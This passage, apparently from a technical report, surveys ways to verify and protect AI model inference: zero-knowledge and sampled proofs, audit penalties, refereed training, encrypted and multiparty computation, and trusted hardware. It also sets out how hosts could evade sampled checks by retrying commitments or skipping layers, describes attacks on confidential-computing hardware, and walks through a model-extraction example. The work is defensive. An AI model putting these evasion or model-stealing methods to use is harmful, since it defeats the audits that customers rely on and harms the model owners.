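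Sable therefore suits only open-weight models for now. Solberg plans to wrap Sable's proof in a second, much smaller proof that would show in zero knowledge that the first is valid. He has built the part that handles the hash function, but not the rest of the arithmetic or the zero-knowledge layer. A customer also needs every prompt in a batch to check the batch's proof, so a host cannot combine requests from different clinics without revealing their prompts to each other.

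### Which uses can bear the cost

Evaluators need few proofs and can wait for them. An auditor could ask for FlashProve proofs of 1,000 answers to confirm that the model under test is the one the developer committed to. Generating the proofs would take less than three hours on one H100, and checking them would take about five hours. Companies that buy access to open-weight models through a routing service, which passes each request to one of many hosts, could use Sable in a similar way because they can compute the commitment themselves from the public weights.

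A tumour detector is much smaller than a language model. Franzese and colleagues estimate that proving a million answers from an image classifier with 42.5 million weights would take 17 years, or about nine minutes per answer. At that rate, the clinic with forty scans a week would need about six hours of proving a week, which is acceptable if a missed tumour can kill a patient. But a host serving 10,000 such clinics would need about 355 machines running around the clock.

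For ordinary chatbots, multiplying the computing bill by 70 or more would eliminate the host's profit, and customers would wait minutes to learn whether an answer was genuine. The problem is worse for AI agents, which call a model many times with long contexts. At Sable's rates, proving a task with 200 calls of 16,384 tokens each would cost $56 and take 22 hours on one processor.

Constantin mentions a more ambitious use, in which regulators check that a company's chips are serving approved models. A few proofs cannot establish this, because they don't show what else the chips were doing. The company would have to account for most of its computing time, and at present producing the proofs would take far more computing time than the work itself.

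Because a host can prove an answer long after giving it, a customer could also pay for ordinary service and demand proofs only for the few answers that matter. This would spread the overhead over all the unquestioned answers. The host would have to commit to every answer at the time it was given and serve a model whose answers it can prove. It would also have to lose more from one failed proof than it saved by cheating on the other answers.

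## Checking a sample, repeating the work, and penalties for cheating

A full proof leaves a cheating host practically no chance of success, but generating one can take 70 times as much computing as producing the answer. Customers who accept a weaker guarantee can get by with far less computing. They can check a sample of the work and punish any cheating they find, or have two workers do the same job and rely on at least one being honest.

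### The penalty that makes honesty pay

Suppose a host saves *g* by cheating on one job, and an auditor catches it with probability *p*. A host that fails a check forfeits the saving and pays a penalty *F*. On average, cheating brings in (1 − *p*)*g* and costs *pF*, so honesty pays when

*pF* > (1 − *p*)*g*.

If a cheaper model saves $0.40 per job and the auditor checks one job in 100, the penalty must exceed 0.99 × $0.40 / 0.01, or $39.60. Checking one job in ten would lower this to $3.60 but require ten times as much checking.

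Checks can also be wrong. If a check detects the cheaper model only 80% of the time, *p* falls to 0.008 and the penalty must exceed $49.60. An honest host that runs a million jobs a day, with 10,000 of them checked and one false alarm per 1,000 checks, would pay ten undeserved penalties a day. It could treat penalties of about $40 each as a running cost, but not if it also lost a customer each time.

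The auditor must be able to collect the penalty. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that customers could pay only for answers that pass a check, but a job that sells for $1 puts only $1 at risk. A deposit can put more at risk if it increases with the amount of unsettled work. Suppose a host cheats on 100,000 jobs before the auditor's first results arrive. After forfeiting the savings on the 1,000 jobs checked, it keeps $39,600, so it would still profit if it lost a $1,000 deposit. If the auditor settled accounts after every 1,000 jobs, a deposit of just over $396 would be enough to deter cheating. An established host also has future business to lose, but a newly registered company may have only its deposit.

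A host facing a $39.60 penalty would pay the auditor almost that much to keep quiet. The auditor therefore needs a deposit too, and somebody has to repeat some of its checks.

The condition also covers only hosts that cheat to save money. If a rival paid the host $10,000 to give one clinic a wrong diagnosis, the penalty would have to exceed $990,000 to deter the host. Even a penalty that large would not help a patient whose case went unchecked.

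### How many parts of a job to check

The auditor can also check only part of each job. If a fraction *s* of the work is bad, a randomly chosen part is good with probability 1 − *s*. Checking *k* random parts therefore catches the host with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

| Share of the work that is bad | Caught with 5 checks | Caught with 20 checks | Caught with 100 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
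|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 99.9999% | almost always | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99.997% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% | 299 |

Sampling is efficient against a host that replaces the whole model, because the number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the job. It is weak against a host that falsifies one step, and a single false value halfway through a network can change the diagnosis even if the host computes every later layer correctly.

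*Seal, Then Sample* measures this trade-off with sampled layerwise proofs, which cover only part of a language model's computation. The host splits the computation into chunks and commits to the values passed between them. It then proves that it correctly computed the chunks at the start and end, which handle the prompt and the answer, and a random selection of the others. The prototype doesn't hide the model's weights.

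For a model with 70 billion weights, the host proved three random chunks out of 161, plus the two ends. The proof took 21 minutes to produce and 46 seconds to check. If one of the 161 chunks is false, an audit has a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of catching it. An auditor would need 37 independent audits for a 50% chance of catching a host that cheats this way every time, and 160 audits for a 95% chance.

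Combining requests into one proof saves time. In a test with a smaller model, one proof covering twelve requests took 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds for twelve separate proofs. However, all twelve requests share one random selection, so they count as only one audit.

### Why a host that can retry needs more checks

The random selection must come after the host has committed to its work. If a hash of the commitments determines the selection, the host can falsify a chunk, compute which chunks would be checked, and, if a false one is included, change the false values slightly and try again without anyone seeing the failed attempt. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. If half the chunks are false, twenty checks would miss them all only about once in a million times, but at that speed a host could make a million attempts in three and a half hours.

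The auditor can prevent this by recording one commitment per request before supplying the random number that determines the selection. A public source of randomness also works if the host cannot register several commitments and use the one that gives the selection it prefers.

Without an outside random number, the proof needs enough checks to withstand the retries. If a host can make *Q* attempts, its chance of success is at most *Q*(1 − *s*)^*k*. *FlashProve-Next*, a single-author preprint from November 2026, allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over a service's lifetime and limits the total chance of success to 2⁻⁴⁰. It reserves half of that chance for other weaknesses in the proof, so for *s* = 0.5 it needs

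2⁶⁴ × (1/2)^*k* ≤ 2⁻⁴¹,

which gives *k* = 105. A host with only one attempt would require 41 checks.

The system takes 105 samples from each of three pools: computation on the input, computation for the generated text, and the choice of each token. With a single pool, a host could use a long prompt to hide bad work on the answer. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, generating the answer takes about 5% of the computation, so few samples would come from that part.

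### Checking floating-point work as the host ran it

In *FlashProve-Next*, the host also serves its ordinary floating-point model instead of the integer model, while software records the values that pass between operations. Afterwards, the host commits to the record and proves that the sampled operations are correct within a rounding tolerance.

Suppose an operation has recorded inputs of 2 and 3 and committed weights of 1.5 and 0.5. The exact result is 2 × 1.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.5. If storing it in a 16-bit format can change it by at most one part in 256, the proof accepts any recorded result between about 4.48 and 4.52. A host that rounded the weight 1.5 to 1.6 would get 4.7 and fail. Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so an honest host's rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer.

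The tolerance has to vary with the operation and its inputs. When large positive and negative terms almost cancel, the rounding error in an honest computation can be larger than the result. The system therefore calculates a tolerance for each operation from a published table of the errors its hardware and software may produce.

In tests on two small language models, none of 392,928 honestly computed blocks exceeded its limit. That result required changing the default settings of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library. With the defaults, 2,268 of 3,024 rows in some of one model's matrix products exceeded the limit, by up to 31 times. An honest host using the defaults could therefore fail the check. The stricter settings reduced serving speed by 1.2% to 2.7%.

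Substituting another model or rounding the weights to four bits pushed the share of bad computation well above the threshold of one half. Skipping layers was harder to catch. A host could skip half the layers and record zeros as their inputs, and the matrix products would pass because any weight times zero is zero. Only 0.01% of the work then counted as bad, though the host had saved 38% of the computation. The revised rule counts work as bad if anything feeding it, up to three stages back, is bad. The preprint gives two figures for this cheat under the new rule, 38% and 98.7%, and only the higher one exceeds the threshold.

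#### The cost of sampling so far

For a model with 0.6 billion weights and an exchange of 152 tokens, generating a proof with all 315 samples took 65 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as running the model. The proof was 150 megabytes and took 12 seconds to check. A version that waits for an outside random number needs only 51 samples per pool, because it allows for fewer retries and accepts a one-in-a-million chance of failure. On a larger graphics processor, the whole process took nine and a half minutes, about 103 times as long as running the model, and the proof was 8 megabytes.

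Even the faster version has a higher overhead than FlashProve's full proofs of a much larger model, so sampling has not yet reduced the overhead of proofs here. The preprint suggests proving only 1% of answers, so that proofs would on average take about as much computation as serving the model. Deterring the host from cheating on the other 99% would then require a penalty.

#### Cheating that the threshold allows

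With the default threshold, a host can skip just under half of the computation in each pool, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, on every answer and never fail for that reason. The preprint argues that common money-saving tricks affect most of the computation, and that mixing two models token by token would require keeping both in memory. This is reasonable for a host trying to save money, but it does little to reassure a clinic if the replaced token is "malignant". Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times as much work for the proof.

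Long texts leave another gap in the checks, because attention takes up much of the computation and many of the links it makes between tokens have almost no effect on the result. In tests with 32,768 tokens, a host that knew which links mattered least could have skipped 52–55% of the computation without exceeding the rounding limits. Recording one more number per token reduced this to 33–37%.

The preprint also excludes some attacks designed to exploit its checks. In one, the host sets the prompt's internal values to zero after an early layer. The author estimates that this could save about 70% of the work on the prompt while making only about 4% of the computation incorrect. Nobody has measured how much this would damage the answers.

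### Following a few paths through the network

Anchuri and colleagues drop the proof of computation altogether. The host commits to every activation in a Merkle tree, and the clinic checks a few of them directly.

1. The clinic picks a random neuron in the last layer.
2. The host opens that neuron's activation, the activations that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
3. The clinic recalculates the neuron's value. With inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 3 and −1, and ReLU, it should be 5.
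4. The clinic picks one of the input neurons at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the original input.

Checking isolated neurons would be less effective because early layers often behave similarly in different models. Checking a path to the input also ensures that the values along it start from the clinic's scan.

| Llama-2-7B, on the same desktop computer | Path checks | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
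| Committing or proving | 5.8 milliseconds | 388 seconds |
| Proof size | about 3.4 megabytes | 183 kilobytes |
| Checking | 12.4 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |

The saving depends on an assumption called trace separation, which is that two models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different activations. If so, a random path through the wrong model would almost certainly contain an inconsistency. The method therefore relies on a claim about how neural networks behave instead of on cryptographic soundness.

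The team tested the claim on two image classifiers, one trained on dogs and cats and the other on dogs and squirrels. The classifiers differed on all 176,100 paths, even though both recognised dogs. The base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B also differed measurably in every transformer block, but that test used only 25 texts. The researchers then tried to forge activations for Llama-2-7B by gradient descent and failed on all of the roughly 3.5 million paths. These results are good evidence that the check catches a host that simply substitutes another model, but a cleverer forgery may work.

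The method offers limited protection against a host that can falsify anything. If the host changes one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a single path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the change, and 100 independent paths would find it at most about 2.4% of the time. The researchers leave full protection for language models as an open problem. Their protocol also reveals the activations and weights along each path, so a company with a secret model would have to add a way to hide them.

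### Repeating parts of a training run

An auditor can avoid these assumptions about activations by repeating some of the work. Proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021, does this for training. The company saves checkpoints of the model's weights during training and gives them to the auditor with the training data. The auditor picks the intervals in which the weights changed most, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and accepts the company's record if every result is close enough to the next checkpoint.

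The selection relies on honest training usually changing the weights gradually, so a large jump is suspicious. But a forger can try to produce a history without large jumps. The allowance for rounding differences makes this easier, because the checkpoints need only be close to what training would produce.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, say that proof-of-learning lacks rigorous security guarantees and that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks. All seven of the method's original designers co-wrote one of the attack papers, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). A security proof would have to show that forging an acceptable history takes about as much work as training. Whether it does depends on unresolved questions about how gradient descent behaves, so changing the tolerance would not by itself resolve the difficulty.

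### Two workers and a referee

Refereed delegation gives a firmer guarantee by having two firms each do the whole job. Suppose the company rents computers from both firms to train its tumour detector. If they return the same weights, the company accepts them. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power, which can be the company itself, can find out who is wrong.

Verde, a system by Arun and colleagues, narrows the dispute in two stages. For a run of 8,000 steps, each firm might save 20 evenly spaced checkpoints and send their hashes to the referee.

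1. The referee finds the first checkpoint at which the hashes differ, which limits the dispute to 400 steps. Both firms rerun those steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 20 steps, and then repeat the process to find the first disputed step.
2. The firms hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree, such as a matrix product. If they agree on its inputs but not its output, the referee repeats that operation alone.

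Checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the firms repeat less than 6% of the training during a dispute. Hashes in a Merkle tree prevent either firm from changing its earlier claims between stages.

The company gets the right result if either firm is honest, even when it doesn't know which one. But if both return the same wrong weights, there is no dispute and the company accepts them. This could happen if the firms collude or rent machines from the same faulty data centre. Arun and colleagues also note that workers need payment for taking part in disputes as well as for the original job. Both firms must also have the training data, so hospitals that will not release their scans cannot use this arrangement.

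### When honest machines disagree

Verde compares hashes, so a difference in the last digit of one weight looks the same as fraud. Honest firms with different graphics processors would often produce such differences, because floating-point totals depend on the order of the additions, which varies with a processor's number of cores and memory.

Verde's software library, RepOps, fixes the order of floating-point operations. When it multiplies matrices, it can calculate different entries at the same time, but it always adds the terms within each entry in the same order. Any processor that follows the same floating-point standard then produces the same bits.

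| Model and processor | Extra time for running | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights), A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, A100 | 98% | 126% (LoRA fine-tuning) |

For the 1-billion-weight model, two workers would together need about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary training run, which is far less than a full proof of training requires. But RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic and one processor per worker, while developers train large models in lower precision on thousands of processors.

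*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) lets the order of arithmetic operations vary and removes its effects by rounding. The company calculates with more digits than it needs, then rounds each intermediate result. Two machines that get 2.4001 and 2.4002 will both round to 2. If they get 2.4999 and 2.5001, one will round down and the other up, so the company records its decision in borderline cases and the auditor follows it. This gave identical results on three types of graphics processor for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

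Arun and colleagues report that training takes 20% to 40% longer, a smaller increase than with RepOps, but that it produces 18 megabytes of rounding decisions per step for GPT-2. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would produce 1.8 terabytes. They also object that the differences between machines are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits.

*TAO* (2025) allows small numerical differences between machines instead of eliminating them. Like Verde, it narrows a dispute to one operation, but it uses a measured error tolerance for each operation to decide where the two sides really disagree. It then checks the disputed operation against a mathematical bound on the rounding error. If that bound is too loose to settle the dispute, a committee votes on whether the difference exceeds what honest machines normally produce. The loser pays a penalty. The method suits ordinary hardware, but a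 cheater can exploit any error within the tolerance, and the committee needs an honest majority.

### Recomputing an answer from its text

An auditor who has the weights can also check a language model's answer by running the finished text through the model in one pass. TOPLOC, a 2025 method by Ong and colleagues, has the host save a short fingerprint of the largest values in the model's last hidden layer. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. The auditor recomputes the values and compares them with the fingerprint, allowing for differences between processors.

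*DiFR* (2025) also tests how the host chose its tokens. The host and the auditor agree on the model, its precision, the sampling settings and the random seed. Suppose the seed gives the fraction 0.62, and the model should choose "malignant" for any fraction from 0.50 to 0.80. Rounding might move the upper boundary to 0.801, but an honest host would still choose "malignant". Rounding would change the token only if the fraction were very close to a boundary. The auditor therefore measures the disagreements across many tokens and decides whether rounding can explain them. *FlashProve-Next* reports that DiFR distinguishes a 4-bit version of a model from the original with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

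Both methods suit open-weight models, which anyone can run. For a closed model, the company would have to give the auditor its weights or run the auditor's program inside trusted hardware. The auditor's program would also need the clinic's scan in readable form, along with any hidden instructions the host had added.

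## Keeping queries and model weights secret during use

The clinic will not show its patients' scans to the host, and the company that trained the tumour detector will not show its weights to the clinic and may not want the host to see them either. Removing names from the files gives limited protection because AI systems can often infer sensitive personal details from redacted text, as South (2025) notes in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*. In practice, most customers send readable data and rely on the host's promise to protect it.

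### What a promise to delete data is worth

Many hosts offer zero data retention (ZDR), meaning they do not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos tested hosts' treatment of the data they receive between July and November 2026. Researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, each with its own web links and working passwords to empty accounts. If anyone used a link or a password, the researchers knew somebody had read that prompt.

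Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the tests exposed break-ins at three hosts, as well as hosts that ignored ZDR settings. According to Constantin, the earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the three hosts knew until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the stolen keys within hours. They almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the host was processing them alongside the bait requests.

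Other leaks happened without a break-in. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the findings, describes a marketplace that passes each request to the cheapest seller, who can read and keep it. Some sellers, who appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, tried to log in to the researchers' test servers. One Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two thirds of the prompts marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection".

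OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many hosts, responded on 22 November. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company dropped three hosts and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is one host's entry point for one model. The tests found no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter notified all potentially affected customers, began checking whether hosts were forwarding requests to third parties, and plans to run similar tests regularly.

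Such tests can show that a host has exposed data, but passing them doesn't prove the data stayed private, because a host that stored every prompt and never opened the links would also pass. Even if the host keeps its promise, an intruder can copy a prompt while the model is processing it. A clinic that wants more than a promise has to make sure the host never has a readable copy of a scan.

### One layer under homomorphic encryption

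Most practical homomorphic schemes hide a number behind a secret key and a little random noise. In a toy version, the clinic's key is *s* = 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 1,000. To encrypt *m*, the clinic picks a random *a* and a small noise value *e*, and sends the pair

(*a*, *as* + 50*m* + *e*).

Suppose a scan has two pixels, 3 and 2, and the first layer has a single neuron with weights 2 and 1.

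1. The clinic encrypts 3 with *a* = 123 and *e* = 1, which gives (123, 12). It encrypts 2 with *a* = 45 and *e* = −1, which gives (45, 414).
2. The host multiplies the first pair by 2 and the second by 1, then adds them to get (291, 438).
3. The clinic computes 438 − 291 × 7, which is 401 modulo 1,000. It divides by 50 and rounds to get 8, the correct value of 2 × 3 + 1 × 2.

The leftover 1 is noise. Decryption fails if the noise reaches 25, and every operation tends to increase it. A deep network therefore needs bootstrapping, a slow procedure that reduces the noise in a ciphertext by running the decryption step under encryption.

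The activation is harder than the weighted sum, because the host can only add and multiply. It cannot test whether a hidden number is positive, as ReLU requires, so designers substitute a polynomial such as

0.12*z*² + 0.5*z* + 0.4.

This polynomial stays within 0.4 of ReLU when *z* is between −4 and 4, but at *z* = −10 it gives 7.4, while ReLU gives 0. The company must keep activations within a known range, and often has to retrain the network to suit the polynomial. Squaring also multiplies two ciphertexts together, which raises the noise much faster than multiplying by a known weight.

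The reply can reveal the weights. In the example, the clinic knows that the host combined 123 and 45 to get 291, and 3 and 2 to get 8. Only the weights 2 and 1 fit both results. To prevent this, the host adds a fresh encryption of zero with enough noise to hide the old noise.

This arrangement protects the clinic from the host, but it doesn't protect the company, because the host uses the weights in readable form in step 2. To hide the weights from the host, the company can run the model on its own machines or encrypt the weights too. If it encrypts them, every multiplication is between two ciphertexts, which is slower.

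### One layer under multiparty computation

Multiparty computation hides the pixels and weights from everyone who takes part. The clinic and the company can run it between themselves, or they can split their secrets among servers whose operators they trust not to collude. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) explain in *Holding Secrets Accountable* that the parties can add shares, or multiply them by a public number, without exchanging messages. They do have to exchange messages to multiply two secrets.

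For that step the parties use three random numbers prepared in advance, *a*, *b* and *c* = *ab*, which neither of them knows in full. To multiply a pixel of 3 by a weight of 2, working modulo 100, they might hold these shares:

| | Pixel (3) | Weight (2) | *a* (17) | *b* (40) | *c* (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 60 | 75 | 5 | 33 | 91 |
| Company | 43 | 27 | 12 | 7 | 89 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of *a* from its share of the pixel and announces the result. The two results add up to *d* = 86, which is 3 − 17 modulo 100.
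2. They do the same with the weight and *b*, and get *e* = 62. Because *a* and *b* are random, *d* and *e* reveal nothing about the pixel or the weight.
3. Each party uses its own shares to compute *c* + *db* + *ea*, and the clinic also adds *de*. The clinic gets 71 and the company gets 35.

The results add up to 106, which is 6 modulo 100. The parties compute the second product, 1 × 2, in the same way and add its shares to those of the first, so they hold shares of 8. Most of the traffic in PrivaDE, the data-buying protocol, consists of random numbers of this kind.

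Unlike the homomorphic version, the secret-sharing version can compute ReLU exactly. The parties convert their shares of 8 into shares of its binary digits, compute a hidden bit that is 1 if the number is positive, and multiply the number by that bit. This takes several rounds of messages, and the next layer cannot start until those rounds finish. If a network needed 1,000 rounds and each took 50 milliseconds to cross the internet, the clinic would spend 50 seconds just waiting for messages.

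### Times for transformers

Language models use the transformer architecture, whose softmax and normalisation steps are even harder to compute on hidden data than ReLU. *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) ran BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights, entirely under homomorphic encryption. An input of 128 tokens took ten minutes on one graphics processor. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported that their system, NEXUS, ran a BERT model in 37.3 seconds with 164 megabytes of traffic. The two teams used different test conditions, so the figures don't show which design is faster. BOLT, a 2024 protocol that combines encryption with multiparty computation, needed about 61 gigabytes of traffic, more than 370 times as much as NEXUS.

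Larger models take longer. In *PUMA* (2023), by Dong, Lu and colleagues, three servers holding shares took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. A clinic could wait ten minutes for a diagnosis from a small model, but five minutes per token is too slow for conversation.

### The extra cost of stopping a malicious party

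All four systems protect only against curious parties. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that a customer who sends malformed messages can recover the weights from several protocols designed for curious parties, using 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only the model's answers. Adopting one of these protocols could therefore make a company's weights easier to steal.

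The usual defence attaches a hidden tag to every hidden value. Alongside their shares of a value *v*, the parties hold shares of its tag, α*v*, where neither party knows α. To add 1 to its share of *v* without being detected, a party would also have to add α to its share of the tag, so it has to guess α. In a large field the guess is almost certainly wrong, and the final check fails.

Muse, which uses such tags, took 1.7 to 2.2 times as long to answer a query as a similar protocol for curious parties, and sent 1.4 times as much data. These figures exclude the preparation, which accounts for most of the extra work. The tests used small image classifiers. Muse also assumes that the host follows the protocol.

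Lycklama and colleagues note that protocols are often much faster if most of the computing parties can be assumed to be honest. A clinic and a company working alone can't rely on that assumption, since each fears that the other will cheat, and one honest party out of two isn't a majority. They would have to bring in outside servers and trust them not to collude.

Hidden queries also make mistakes harder to investigate. If a patient complains about a missed tumour, the host has no readable record of the scan. Lycklama and colleagues designed a system called Arc to address this. With each prediction, the clinic receives a receipt that identifies the exact model and training data. In a later dispute, the parties put the originals into a separate multiparty computation, which checks them against the receipt before running the audit. This check is up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives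 the researchers compared it with.

### Trusted hardware and what the customer checks

Trusted hardware lets a model run at nearly its usual speed because the data stays readable during computation. The data is readable only inside a protected machine, whose main memory the processor encrypts.

1. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The resulting value is called a measurement.
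2. The software creates an encryption key pair inside the machine and keeps the private key there.
3. The processor signs a report, the attestation, containing the measurement, the public key and a fresh random number from the clinic.
4. The clinic's program checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the random number is the one it sent, that debugging is off, and that the measurement matches software an auditor has examined.
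5. The clinic encrypts the scan with the public key and sends it.

When a model runs on a graphics processor, that chip must also produce an attestation. The company can run the same checks before it releases the key to its encrypted weights. The host then stores and runs the model without being able to read the weights or the scans. With homomorphic encryption, the host could read the weights unless the company encrypted them too.

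*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that turning on the protection reduced the number of tokens an H100 could process per second by 4% to 8%, and by less with large batches and long inputs. A FlashProve proof takes far more computing and does not hide the prompt from the host.

Several companies already offer private inference. Apple runs part of its AI on protected servers called Private Cloud Compute, and Meta uses a system called Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp. Smaller hosts such as Phala and NEAR AI sell protected access to open-weight models. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing private inference in November. The market is still small, with hosts that use trusted hardware handling at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day.

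### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a device between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM, from a team led by KU Leuven, used about $50 worth of parts to defeat protections made by Intel and AMD. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, recovered the key that an Intel processor uses to sign attestations. Both worked on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5 memory and newer Intel and AMD designs. An attacker with a stolen signing key can make an unprotected machine look protected, and the TEE.fail team showed that this also undermines the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors.

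Intel and AMD replied that their designs are not meant to resist attackers with physical access to the memory. That limit is reasonable if the host is honest and fears outside hackers, but much less reassuring if the clinic mainly worries about the host, which owns the building and employs the people who service the machines.

DDRop, a newer attack from 2026, feeds a processor old encrypted data in place of current data, and works against both Intel and AMD. The attacker needs a device on the memory connection and control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described two attacks that expose data in AMD's protected machines. Mior can also change the memory and forge attestation reports.

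Even with a genuine attestation, the clinic can be wrong about which machine it is talking to, because the attestation report identifies the software but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research on connections that rely on attestation, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker who controls one compromised machine can redirect a customer to it while the customer believes it has checked a legitimate server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affects Meta's Private Processing, among other systems.

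### Failures in the software around the hardware

The intruders of November 2026 did not need any of these attacks. Miller writes that Phala, which sells only protected inference, was apparently one of the three hosts that OpenRouter dropped. Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attackers had also broken into a monitoring dashboard outside the protected machine. Miller concludes that the hardware should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

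NEAR AI's protection was on when an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the program that served the models inside the protected machine. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on 8 November the intruder could have observed customers' requests, including those in confidential mode. A clinic that checked the attestation would have found nothing wrong, because the attestation correctly identified the software that contained the flaw.

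Someone therefore has to examine the software for flaws, but few people do. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software these hosts depend on. Volunteers do most of the reviewing. One group had warned in August that some of NEAR AI's control functions required no password, but missed the two steps the intruder later combined.

Resellers add another risk. Venice, which passes encrypted prompts to protected machines, left the key for encrypting the answer outside the encrypted part of the request. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could have substituted their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

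A clinic that uses trusted hardware still has to trust the chip manufacturers, anyone with physical access to the servers, whoever wrote each program inside the protected machine, and any reseller in between. It no longer has to trust the host's ordinary staff or the host's promise to delete data, but only if the clinic's software checks the attestation.

### Customers who copy the model

Suppose none of these protections fail. The clinic still receives answers, and each one tells it something about the weights. Take a logistic regression model with two inputs, whose score (the logarithm of the odds that a growth is malignant) is

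*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*.

A clinic that queries the model at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) might calculate scores of −1, 1 and 0.5 from the probabilities it receives. The first score gives *b* = −1. Subtracting that from the other two gives *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 1.5, so the clinic has copied the whole model with three queries. Copying a model with *d* input features takes *d* + 1 queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method on commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

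The weights of deep networks are harder to extract, but customers can still recover part of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. More often, someone copying a model trains their own on its answers, which is called distillation, and gets similar behaviour without learning the original weights.

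Cryptography cannot prevent a clinic from using a model's answers to copy it, because even a protocol that withstands malicious parties has to give the clinic those answers. The host can give less detail, for example by returning "benign" instead of a probability of 93.7%, so that copying the model takes more queries. But a doctor may need the probability to decide on a biopsy.

#### Rate limits

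A clinic that submits forty scans a week gets about 2,080 answers a year. If a good copy of the model needed 50,000 answers, the clinic would take 24 years to collect them, and a limit slightly above normal use would stop it from going much faster. But twenty-four clinics working together could finish in about a year, and a copier can open accounts under false names. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which is not unusual for a busy customer.

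Hosts look for suspicious patterns in the queries to detect such campaigns. Under homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation, the host can count the queries but not read them, so the privacy that protects honest clinics also hides copiers. As a compromise, the host could require the clinic to prove in zero knowledge that a genuine scanner signed each hidden scan. This would block artificial queries such as (1, 0), but not a copier with a large archive of real scans.

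#### Watermarks and contracts

A watermark can help prove that a model was copied, but it doesn't prevent the copying. *DAWN* (2019), by Szyller, Atli and colleagues, gives deliberately wrong answers to fewer than 0.5% of queries and records them. A copy trained on those answers tends to repeat the mistakes, while an independently trained model is unlikely to. The method is unsuitable for a tumour detector, where any of the deliberate mistakes could give a patient the wrong diagnosis.

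Language models have more room for a watermark because many wordings are equally good. The host can use a secret key to favour some tokens slightly, and models trained on the resulting text pick up the same preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected this preference with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked, with access to the suspect model's weights. A host that also proves its answers are correct would have to include the watermarking rule in the statement it proves, or the altered token choices would make honest proofs fail.

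A contract can forbid copying and set damages, but it helps only if the company can identify the copier, show that copying took place, and sue in a court that will enforce the judgment. A watermark supplies some of the evidence. Contracts should therefore work better against a registered clinic than against an anonymous account in another country.

### A trusted model as the neutral party

Cryptographic protocols need an exact program, and some questions between rivals don't have one. Suppose the company wants to know whether a hospital's written case notes cover the kinds of tumour the company's detector misses. The hospital will not show its notes, and the company will not describe the detector's weaknesses. A human mediator could read both sides' files and give an opinion, but that judgment is hard to write as a set of equations.

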